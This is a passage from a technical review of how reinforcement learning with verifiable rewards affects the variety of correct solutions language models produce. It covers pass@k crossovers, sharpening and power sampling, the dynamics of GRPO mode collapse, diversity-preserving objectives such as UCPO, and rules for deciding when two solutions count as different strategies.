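Researchers also disagree about what the crossover means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during RLVR, which the paper takes as evidence of new reasoning ability, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems as training continued. The evidence for new ability is uncertain because a problem that the base model solves with probability P = 0.001 per attempt has a 77% chance of producing no correct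 answer in 256 attempts. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of these problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides with a theorem that a crossover occurs if and only if the losses from training extend into a well-populated tail of problems that the base model rarely solves. The paper applies the theorem to the crossover that Yue and colleagues reported and to the ProRL project's claim that longer training keeps the trained model ahead. Yang's results complicate the application to ProRL, since the project's own 1.5-billion-parameter model was one of the two that crossed.

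### Problems that training loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossover "pass@k inversion" and looks for the problems that cause it. Across three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@1 on the competition benchmark Omni-MATH rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That drop is about the size of the variation between runs, although all three runs ended below the base model. On the easier MATH500, the trained model was still ahead at k = 256.

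According to Zhou, the losses came mainly from "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 percentage points. However, the paper's counts of lost problems are hard to reconcile, since it lists an average of 654 among the boundary problems and only 201 overall.

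Zhou explains the inversion with a simple model in which each problem has one correct mode and one incorrect mode, and training puts all the probability on one of them. If the base model solves a problem with probability P = 0.01, its pass@256 is 0.92. When training puts all the probability on the wrong answer, pass@256 falls to 0, while pass@1 falls by only 0.01. On a problem with P = 0.30, putting all the probability on the right answer raises pass@1 by 0.70 but leaves pass@256 almost unchanged, since it was already close to 1. The gains therefore appear at small k and the losses at large k. Zhou acknowledges that the simple model leaves out problems with several kinds of correct solution, so it produces a crossover without any loss of variety among correct solutions.

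Yang found the same thing on individual problems. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. For each of the two trained models whose pass@k curves crossed the base model's, there were 33 problems out of 1,060 that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. When Yang removed these problems, the crossover disappeared. On each of them, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, in more than half of the attempts on average. The failures didn't come from running out of tokens or garbling answers.

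Yang also trained several versions of a single base model and counted the different final answers each gave per problem. GRPO reduced the average from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. Each problem has one right answer, so nearly all of the lost answers were wrong. Pass@k changed much less. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and trailed by only 10 to 17 problems at k = 4,096. A model trained with SFT averaged 8.6 different answers per problem, less than half the base model's average, yet it was ahead of the base model at every k and led by 24 problems at k = 4,096. So even the variety of final answers, which is the kind of variety pass@k can reward, does not reliably predict whether pass@k will rise or fall.

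A small net change can also hide larger gains and losses. In *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the mathematics problems tested and gained 5.4%, a net loss of 0.9%. Pass@256 fell further on a set of basic Python problems, from 91.5% to 85.6%. Kim and colleagues say that pass@256 captures "diversity-driven coverage of the solution space", but in both cases they measured the number of problems solved. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines exploration as an increase in the set of correct reasoning paths and then measures it with pass@128. A new correct path for a problem that the model already solves easily would barely change that score.

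### Guessing at large k

At large k, a base model may solve some problems by lucky guessing, especially when a benchmark has few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts per question. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random, with no reasoning, would reach 0.987 with only 128 attempts. Such guessing is the extreme case of hedging between rival answers.

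Cover@τ helps here because a model that guesses has a low P on every question. On a harder version of the same questions, the base model was well ahead of the trained models on pass@k at large k and on Cover@τ at thresholds below 0.01, but its Cover@τ had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model solved 1.1% of the problems with at least 80% reliability, compared with 12.0% for a model trained with GRPO.

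*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested how far guessing can go on ordinary benchmarks. Its baseline ignores the question and submits the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set for every problem. On 128 problems from MATH, this list solved 73% with 1,000 guesses per problem. Every model in the Pythia family, a set of older and mostly small language models, did worse. *Keep Guessing?* also examined ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine.

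The much stronger Llama-3-70B solved 97% with 1,000 samples, so guessing cannot explain all of its success. But 10 samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list solved 91%, so replacing the other 990 samples with the list lowered the result by only six percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the list, because the list never repeats an answer and a sampled model often does.

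Guessing could therefore contribute to a crossover. If the base model spreads its answers over many plausible numbers and the trained model gives mostly one, the base model will get more problems right by chance. But guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand on AIME 2024, as they had on GSM8K. Among the hardest problems the base model solved, they could judge the reasoning clearly for six, and five of those had at least one sound solution. Crossovers also occur in programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests. Guessing is most likely to matter with weak models, short numerical answers and thousands of samples.

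### Splitting samples between strategies

There is one setting in which using more strategies directly raises pass@k. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, start from the observation that a model may be able to use two strategies but tends to pick the same one in every attempt at a given problem. If that strategy doesn't work on the problem, more samples are of little use. Their solution is to force an even split. If the strategies succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then k/2 attempts with each give

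pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) (1 − p₂)^(k/2).

Splitting the attempts evenly between the two strategies beats picking one at random for each attempt whenever their success rates, p₁ and p₂, differ, as with the numbered strategies of Shah and colleagues. Wu and colleagues prove that the even split is also better on average when the model's preference varies by problem, as long as the model picks each strategy half the time on average and its preference is unrelated to which strategy works.

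Splitting samples evenly between two strategies can raise pass@k substantially when the model favors the worse one. Suppose one strategy succeeds with probability 0.50 on a problem, the other succeeds with probability 0.01, and the model uses the worse one 95% of the time. An ordinary sample then succeeds with probability P = 0.0345, and eight of them give a pass@8 of 0.24. Four samples with each strategy give 0.94. If the model instead used the better strategy 95% of the time, ordinary sampling would give 0.99, so splitting would lower pass@8 slightly, to 0.94.

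Wu and colleagues tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player given 10, 10, 4 and 6 can reach 16 with (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. They trained models on two search methods: depth-first search, which follows one sequence of steps to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which advances many sequences together. Both methods had a limited search budget and used rules of thumb to discard unpromising sequences, so each failed on some puzzles that the other could solve.

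After ordinary training on a mixture of depth-first and breadth-first examples, the models used mainly one method on many of the puzzles. Balancing the mixture equally did not raise pass@k. Training a separate model for each method and dividing the samples equally between them raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, or by up to 20% on puzzles chosen because one of the methods almost always failed. Some of this gain may come from using two models, since splitting the training data at random also helped in some cases, though less than splitting it by method.

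The approach also worked on mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from two stronger models, with a label in the prompt indicating which to imitate. When they divided the samples equally between the labels, the model needed only 256 samples on AIME 2025 to match the pass@1024 of ordinary training. For data without labels, they grouped the training examples by their effect on the model's weights and treated each group as a strategy, which improved results by up to 10%. After reinforcement learning, models from the two kinds of training had the same pass@1, but the mode-conditioned version had a higher pass@k from k = 2 onward.

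The "modes" in these experiments are strategies for attempting a problem, and either strategy can fail, whereas the solution modes in the earlier sections are groups of correct answers only. If both search methods would solve a particular Countdown puzzle every time, using both instead of one would add a solution mode but leave pass@k at 1.

### When pass@k is a fair sign of variety

Pass@k is therefore reasonable indirect evidence of variety when a model's strategies fail on different problems, as the two search methods do. A model that loses one of these methods can no longer solve the problems that only that method could solve, so its pass@k at large k falls. The inference is safest when the models have the same pass@1, because the formula for two samples then implies that any difference in pass@2 comes from how evenly P is distributed over the problems. The comparison after reinforcement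 learning by Wu and colleagues meets this condition, but most comparisons between a base model and its trained version do not, because training usually raises pass@1 a lot.

The answers must also be hard to guess, so formal proofs and programs with thorough tests are more suitable than short numerical answers. The evidence is stronger if someone has checked which strategies the model used, as Wu and colleagues did for Countdown, because guessing can also spread P more evenly.

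Losing a strategy can noticeably lower pass@k only on problems where the remaining strategies often fail. If a model solves a quadratic correctly 99% of the time by factoring, its pass@4 is above 0.9999999 whether or not it can still use the quadratic formula. RLVR raises many problems to similarly high success rates, so as a model improves, a lost strategy would show up in pass@k on fewer problems.

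## Sharpening and spreading: how probability moves between solutions

Training or a change in sampling settings can alter a model's answers to a problem in three basic ways. The model can become more accurate while its solutions keep their relative frequencies. It can become more accurate while one solution gains probability and the others lose it. Or its solutions can become more equally likely while its accuracy stays the same. The table shows each change for a model that starts with two correct solutions, at probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, and is wrong in the other half of its samples.

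| Change | Probability of each correct solution | P | Ratio between them | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.938 |
| P rises, mode shares stay the same | 0.571, 0.380 | 0.951 | 1.5 | 0.99999 |
| P rises, mode shares concentrate (sharpening) | 0.794, 0.157 | 0.951 | 5.1 | 0.99999 |
| P stays the same, mode shares even out (spreading) | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.938 |

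In this example, sharpening makes the second solution rarer even though P nearly doubles. Pass@k is still the same at every k as it would be if the solutions' shares had not changed. Spreading does not change pass@k either.

### What "sharpening" means

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses it is more certain of. It measures certainty with a "self-reward", a score that the model itself gives to a response. An obvious choice is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Low-temperature sampling is then a rough way to sharpen a model while it answers, and training the model on its own high-scoring responses sharpens it by changing its weights.

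This definition doesn't mention correctness. Huang and colleagues use a separate term, the "sharpening mechanism", for cases where the responses with the highest self-reward also perform best on the task. They take the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that this is common. On their account, models often have knowledge that doesn't appear in ordinary samples, because the best responses are hard to find.

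Later papers use "sharpening" more broadly. Yang and colleagues apply it to any shift of probability toward outputs that a model already favors, and Lochab and colleagues use it when summarizing studies of how RLVR narrows a base model. But the verifier in RLVR gives an unlikely correct solution the same reward as a likely one. Sharpening is therefore not part of RLVR by definition, and if it happens in practice, something other than the reward must cause it.

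### Raising probabilities to a power

The sharpened row of the table comes from raising the probability of every answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The calculation treats each solution as a single output and assumes the wrong half consists of five different answers at 0.10 each. The fourth powers are 0.0081 and 0.0016 for the correct solutions and 0.0001 for each wrong answer, for a total of 0.0102. Dividing by that total gives 0.794 and 0.157 for the correct solutions and 0.049 for all the wrong answers together.

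Pass@4 rises from 0.94 to nearly 1, while the ratio between the probabilities of the two correct solutions grows from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. The chance that two correct samples use different solutions falls from 48% to 28%.

P rises in this example only because the errors are scattered. If the model gave the same wrong answer half the time, the fourth power would increase that answer's probability to 0.87. P would fall to 0.13 and pass@4 to 0.44, but the ratio between the correct solutions' probabilities would still be 5.1. The wrong outputs affect how a given power changes pass@k, but not how it changes the ratio between two correct outputs.

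The result also depends on how many outputs make up each mode. Suppose a model factors a quadratic in one fixed wording with probability 0.20, and uses the quadratic formula in three different wordings with probability 0.10 each. The formula is the more common method, with a total probability of 0.30. Raising the distribution to the fourth power makes factoring more than five times as common as the formula, because the power applies to each wording separately.

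Lowering the temperature to 0.25 also applies the fourth power, but to one token at a time, which can produce quite different results. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it chooses equally between two endings, and after B it always continues the same way. The three complete answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Raising these to the fourth power makes the B answer the most common, at 61%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model chooses between A and B before the split between A's endings has any effect, so it chooses B only 16% of the time.

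### Power sampling in real models

Power sampling draws complete answers in proportion to their probabilities raised to a chosen power. It needs no extra training and no verifier. Yang and colleagues used this method to get their results on majority votes. They set the power to four and tested models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on benchmarks of programming, competition mathematics and university physics. To save computation, they took eight ordinary samples per problem and weighted each one to approximate the effect of the power.

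In the setting that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the typical P rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while the typical margin of the correct answer over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Within the correct answers, probability moved into a narrower group of answers that were already likely under the model. This is the pattern of the fourth-power example, but the study measured how likely the correct answers were, not which methods those answers used. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowing doesn't by itself establish a change in modes.

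The same power can have very different effects on different problems. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by d, raising the probabilities to the fourth power multiplies their ratio by exp(3d), which is about 20 when d is 1 and over 3 million when d is 5. In the worst case, the weighted vote of Nvidia's Nemotron model on competition mathematics scored 15.7%, compared with 34.1% for an unweighted vote and 21.5% for a single sample. Yang and colleagues then tried a gentler rule that weights answers by their rank within each problem and limits the advantage of the top ones. It left the typical margin at 0.133 and beat the unweighted vote in five of nine settings, with one tie.

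### Why RLVR concentrates solutions

Many RLVR setups include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own samples, where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Training then tries to maximize

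average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best possible distribution has a simple form. Define π* as π_ref × exp(r/β) divided by Z, where r is an answer's reward and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when π equals π*. If correct answers have reward 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimum multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling, so P rises and the mode shares do not change. With β = 0.337, the probabilities of the two solutions rise from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.571 and 0.380, as in the second row of the table.

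This kind of penalty also preserves any imbalance the reference model had, and it can limit accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested it on a model with half a billion parameters. In a task that involved planning with a limited set of ingredients, two correct answers had a 93% chance of being different solutions at β = 0.3, close to the starting model's 91%. In algebra, the same setting produced a pass@8 of 0.207, compared with 0.816 for a method that replays stored solutions.

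Many training runs use a very small penalty or none. Every policy that is always correct is then equally good, and which one the model approaches depends on the path training takes.

To follow that path in the simplest case, give each answer i its own adjustable weight zᵢ and let its probability πᵢ be exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all answers. This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into token probabilities. Raising zᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other probability πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. If answer i is correct, adding up these changes over all the correct answers gives the slope of P:

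∂P/∂zᵢ = πᵢ(1 − P).

Gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so the more common of two correct answers gets the larger increase. The log of the ratio between their probabilities is zᵢ − zⱼ, and it grows at the rate

(1 − P)(πᵢ − πⱼ).

Any gap between the leader and another solution therefore grows, and it grows faster as it widens. For the two solutions at 0.30 and 0.20, with five wrong answers at 0.10 each, the path can be calculated exactly because exp(−zᵢ) − exp(−zⱼ) stays constant for any two correct answers. Both solutions gain probability until P reaches 0.742, when they have 0.514 and 0.228. The second then loses probability, and at P = 0.951 they have 0.845 and 0.106. The ratio is then 8.0, which is more concentrated than the fourth power made it at the same P. At P = 0.99 the ratio is about 30.

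In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a version of this result for any rewards. If outcomes i and j have probabilities πᵢ and πⱼ, the log of the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ grows at the rate πᵢaᵢ − πⱼaⱼ, where a is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. For correct answers with a reward of 1, a equals 1 − P, which gives the formula above. The theorem assumes a separate softmax weight for each outcome, a reward only at the end, and continuous gradient ascent with no sampling error.

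Sinha and colleagues' proof includes neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness), so they go too far in calling the resulting collapse inevitable and saying that the equation holds regardless of either term. A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum preserves the original ratios. However, their experiments show that an entropy bonus may be too weak to prevent the collapse. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but nearly all of its samples eventually went to the destination with more paths.

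Lochab and colleagues analyze GRPO directly, including the fact that it learns from a finite group of samples. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, they find that the expected change in the log-ratio after one update is

η A⁺ G (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the score that each correct sample receives and G is the number of samples in the group. The reasoning is that correct samples all have the same score, so a solution that appears in more of them gets a larger total push. The result assumes a finite set of solutions with separate weights, and it treats A⁺ as fixed, although in GRPO it depends on how many samples in the group are correct.

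Random sampling can also make one solution more likely than another when they start out equal. If two solutions are equally likely and a group contains eight correct samples, they split evenly only 27% of the time. Any other split favors one of the solutions. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a toy policy that had 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When they began equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied.

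Once a solution becomes rare, it seldom appears in a group of samples, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible, which is approximately true for their toy policy but too strong for a language model. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that a network's answers share parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one answer can also change the probability of another that was not sampled. Because of this sharing, none of these formulas can predict how fast a real model's probability will concentrate.

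Changing the details of the algorithm doesn't necessarily improve mode coverage. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, with MaxRL, which divides by the group's average reward instead. In the simple softmax setting, both methods' expected updates point in the direction of the gradient of P, so they follow the same average path at different speeds and have the same mode shares at the same P. This is true of any method in which a sample's score depends only on which samples in the group were correct.

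### Training on pass@k

If training on single attempts concentrates solutions, rewarding success in any of k attempts might seem to be the remedy. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, shows why it can't be one within a single problem. By the chain rule,

∇ pass@k = k(1 − P)^(k−1) ∇P,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Pass@k training multiplies a problem's usual update by a positive number and leaves its direction unchanged.

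The multiplier does change the balance between problems. With k = 8, it is 5.6 for a problem with P = 0.05, 0.06 for one with P = 0.5 and less than a millionth for one with P = 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. Yu notes, however, that when P is close to zero, a group usually contains no correct sample, so the estimated gradient is zero no matter how large the multiplier is.

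Yu nevertheless recommends pass@k as a diagnostic of diversity, partly because the gap between pass@k and pass@1 vanishes as a model concentrates on one mode. That gap equals (1 − P) − (1 − P)^k, so it vanishes as P approaches 1, just as quickly for a model that divides its correct answers evenly among ten modes as for one that uses a single mode.

The score for each sample also doesn't depend on which solution the sample uses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from a score that credits a sample for improving on the best of k − 1 others. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct sample earns credit only when all the others fail. Suppose 2 of 8 samples are correct and k is 4. Each correct sample's score is the chance that 3 others drawn from the remaining 7 are all wrong, which is C(6, 3)/C(7, 3) = 20/35, or 0.57. This score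 is the same whether the two correct samples use the same solution or different ones.

These scores are never negative, which makes the updates noisier than necessary. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the scores in each group average zero, in a method called MaxPO. Compared with an earlier pass@k method, MaxPO raised average pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Better gradient estimates can help a model solve more problems, but the results don't show whether it solves them in more ways.

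Lochab and colleagues provide some evidence on both questions. Their comparison methods included Pass@k Training, which Zhipeng Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. On three models, its average pass@64 was 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than GRPO's, but its pass@1 was 5 to 7 points lower. They measured variety as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that did not appear in the other correct answers to the same problem. This share was 0.187 for Pass@k Training and 0.182 for GRPO, a very small difference.

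A small gain in variety may occur because pass@k training stops earlier on the path that ordinary training follows, rather than because it favors rare solutions. In the two-solution example, the ratio is 2.25 at P = 0.742 and 8.0 at P = 0.951. With k = 8, the multiplier is below 0.001 by the earlier point, so training would nearly stop there, with more balanced solutions and lower accuracy. The drop in pass@1 fits this explanation, but Lochab and colleagues did not test it.

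### Training for balanced solutions

Changing the mode shares requires an objective that depends on them. An entropy bonus depends on them, but it rewards randomness over all answers, including wrong ones. With a bonus of size τ, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward. The correct answers are then equally likely, but every wrong answer also keeps some probability. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus leaves wrong answers with no probability, but this cannot happen because exp(r/τ) is always positive.

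How much probability the wrong answers keep depends on how many there are. With 3 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, P at the optimum is above 0.999 for τ = 0.1 but only 0.32 for τ = 1. A language model can produce far more than 17 wrong answers. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, the measure of distinct expressions was 0.154 with an entropy bonus, lower than the 0.182 for GRPO.

Their own method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), applies the pressure only within the correct answers. For each problem it maximizes

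log P − τ KL(u ‖ q),

where q is the model's distribution over correct answers and u gives each of them an equal share. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes imbalance. The only policy that maximizes the objective is always correct and uses every correct answer equally often.

In the softmax setting, the effect on two correct answers is easy to calculate. Under this objective, the log-ratio between them changes at the rate

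(1 − P − τ)(qᵢ − qⱼ).

With τ = 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues used, the gap between the leading answer and the rest keeps widening until P reaches 0.8, then narrows.

UCPO, the version run on language models, is milder. It keeps the total score that GRPO gives to the correct samples but shifts part of it toward the less probable ones. If two correct samples have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, UCPO gives them 48% and 52% of the total, respectively, instead of half each. When every sample in a group is correct, GRPO's scores are all zero, so the correction disappears too. By the same softmax calculation, UCPO slows the concentration by about a fifth but does not reverse it.

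Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the change in average score relative to GRPO, in percentage points.

| Model | Pass@k Training, pass@1 | Pass@k Training, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −6.7 | +3.1 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +3.6 |
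| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.3 | +2.8 | −0.1 | +4.8 |

UCPO gained more at pass@64 than Pass@k Training did and lost much less at pass@1. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three more problems out of 30. The evidence for greater variety is UCPO's score for distinct expressions, which was 0.215, compared with 0.182 for GRPO. This improvement is real but modest, which is consistent with a correction that slows concentration. d'Aliberti and colleagues later found that replaying stored solutions beat UCPO on both accuracy and variety across their tasks, although they did not tune UCPO for those tasks.

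Sinha and colleagues propose a stronger correction, which divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group. If 6 of 8 samples give one correct solution and 2 give another, each copy of the rarer one gets three times the reward, and the two solutions receive the same total. They tested it on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, so they could count how many a model found. The share of valid answers found rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with the correction for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional block structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. GRPO had a KL penalty in these tests, so the penalty alone was not enough to preserve variety.

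Another approach rewards samples for differing from the rest of their group. *SetPO*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, compares whole answers using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and gives a bonus to each answer that makes the group more varied. On Countdown puzzles, the mode score rose from 2.3 with GRPO to 3.5 in one setting and from 2.1 to 3.2 in another. Wrong answers can earn the bonus too, but average pass@1 on mathematics still rose from 47.2% to 52.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

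UCPO's theory treats each correct answer as a group of texts that share a strategy, but its training weights come from the probabilities of individual texts, so balancing the texts can leave the strategies unbalanced. If a model can write a solution using the quadratic formula in nine ways and one using factoring in only one way, giving all ten texts equal probability would put 90% of the correct mass on the formula.

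## When two correct solutions count as different

Researchers mainly use four kinds of rule to decide whether two correct answers belong to the same solution mode. They compare final answers, the results of an executable check, strategies (as judged by a person or model), or wording (directly or through embeddings). The same samples can contain one mode under one rule and many under another.

### Six solutions to one problem

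*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee and colleagues, June 2026), a study of how well common measures of variety detect different strategies, prints six correct solutions from one language model to a geometry problem. The problem is to find the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The answer is 4√10. All six solutions first work out that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses the law of cosines, and one uses Stewart's theorem, which gives the length of any line from a corner of a triangle to the opposite side.

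The bisector formula is a special case of Stewart's theorem, so a person could reasonably count two methods or three. The table's last column gives the average number of modes among three solutions chosen at random from the six.

| Rule | Group sizes | Modes in all six | Average modes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same final answer | 6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Same method, merging the formula with Stewart's theorem | 5, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
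| Same method, keeping them apart | 4, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Same wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3.0 |

The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model writes the formula solution in six different wordings, while another writes the formula solution three times and the law-of-cosines solution three times, repeating each word for word. The first model has six modes if we count wordings but one if we count methods, while the second has two either way.

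### Final answers and executable checks

Comparing final answers works when a problem has several right ones. If the task is to name an integer whose square is 4, then 2 and −2 are different solutions. On the quadratic from the first section, this rule misses the difference between factoring and using the formula because both give the same roots. Most mathematics benchmarks have one right answer per problem, so the rule can count at most one mode for each problem. A program that compares answers as text can also overcount by treating 4√10 and √160 as different.

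An executable check can remove such accidental differences. In Countdown, d'Aliberti and colleagues treat expressions that differ only in the order of an addition or multiplication as the same solution, so 4 + 6 and 6 + 4 count once. For programs, the usual check is whether they give the same output. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) points out that this check counts insertion sort and bubble sort as the same solution because they return the same sorted list, even though they are different algorithms.

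*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes identical output on every input as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms. It adds that no general procedure can establish even this when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In practice, a check runs a limited number of inputs, so it may treat two programs as equivalent when they would give different outputs on an untested input.

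### Judging the strategy

A person or a language model can judge whether two solutions use the same strategy. This approach treats factoring and the quadratic formula as different, and ignores how much arithmetic each solution writes out. But competent judges can disagree about what counts as the same strategy.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted human solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 strategies by the decisive step in each argument. One problem asks how many towers of 8 cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube out. The quickest solution uses the fact that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. Another adds the numbers of towers that leave out a red, blue or green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

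The coders counted these as the problem's two strategies. They classed solutions that used generating functions as casework, because the algebra encodes the same cases. They also classed as casework a GPT-5.4 solution that started with all possible colorings and subtracted those using too many cubes of one color. Someone who regarded these two approaches as separate methods would count four strategies.

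People can still apply a rule like this fairly consistently. On 30 of the problems, pairs of human coders agreed on 93.3% of decisions about which strategies were present. Yang and colleagues then had two language models label the strategies in AI-written solutions. When people reviewed a sample of labels that both models agreed on, they assigned the same strategy 84.7% of the time.

Four leading models from early 2026 solved between 95% and 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several strategies in a single response, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered 150 of the 217 human strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 100. The comparison is demanding because the human list pools the work of an online community. But on a subset of 20 problems, even three responses per problem recovered at most 39 of 55 strategies.

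### Comparing wording, embeddings and steps

Comparing texts takes much less work than judging strategies, and it is good at finding near copies. Some metrics, such as UCC@k, count clusters of similar texts. But a small change in wording can mean a large change in method. Zhang and Lu give the example of two programs that plan a route through a set of cities. One always goes to the nearest remaining city and the other to the farthest. Their code differs only in one function name, so a text comparison treats them as almost identical.

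A whole-text embedding has a similar problem with long solutions, because the method may account for little of the text. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tried to solve this by comparing individual steps. A language model first summarizes each solution as a short list of steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. The metric then matches every step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one and averages the distances:

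D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)].

Here m is the number of steps in the shorter solution A, aᵢ and bⱼ are the vectors for the steps of A and B, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If B is only a more detailed version of A, every step of A has a close match in B, so the score is near zero.

However, averaging can hide the one step that matters. Suppose two solutions to the triangle problem have three steps each. The first two steps are nearly the same, at a distance of 0.05 each, and the last steps use different theorems, at a distance of 0.50. The score is the average, 0.20. Two loose paraphrases of a single method would get the same score if each pair of steps were 0.20 apart.

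Ju and colleagues tested how often each method could pick two solutions with different strategies from a problem's set of solutions, as judged by a separate model. Reasoning Path Divergence succeeded on 53% of 100 problems, compared with 48% for embeddings of summaries, 40% for embeddings of full solutions and 27% for a random choice. The paper also reports that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy on 58% of the problems in the dataset from which the test problems were drawn. If both figures used the same rule for what counts as a different strategy, success on much more than 42% would be unlikely, so the two model judges probably used different standards.

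They then used the metric to choose training data. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 problems with three varied solutions each had an average pass@16 about 2.8% higher than one trained on 300 problems with one solution each. Because pass@1 was similar, this is fair evidence of more varied strategies, but they had also used the metric to select the 100 problems, so the extra solutions may not explain the whole gain.

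### Testing the measures against human judgment

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* starts from an explicit definition. Two solutions take different approaches if they use

- different mathematical tools, such as algebra and geometry,
- different definitions or structures, such as an explicit formula for a sequence and a rule that derives each term from earlier ones, or
- different ways of representing the problem, such as coordinates and classical geometric constructions.

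To see whether people could apply this definition, the researchers showed 80 pairs of correct solutions to 17 graduate students. They agreed with one another 80% of the time. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. The definition may be harder to apply than these rates suggest, because the researchers kept only problems for which they could find clear pairs of both kinds.

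They then told GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach, merging doubtful cases and ignoring differences in notation, detail or the order of steps. Its groupings matched 85% of the human labels. On the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous, the match was 96.9%, so most of the mismatches were on pairs where the annotators themselves disagreed.

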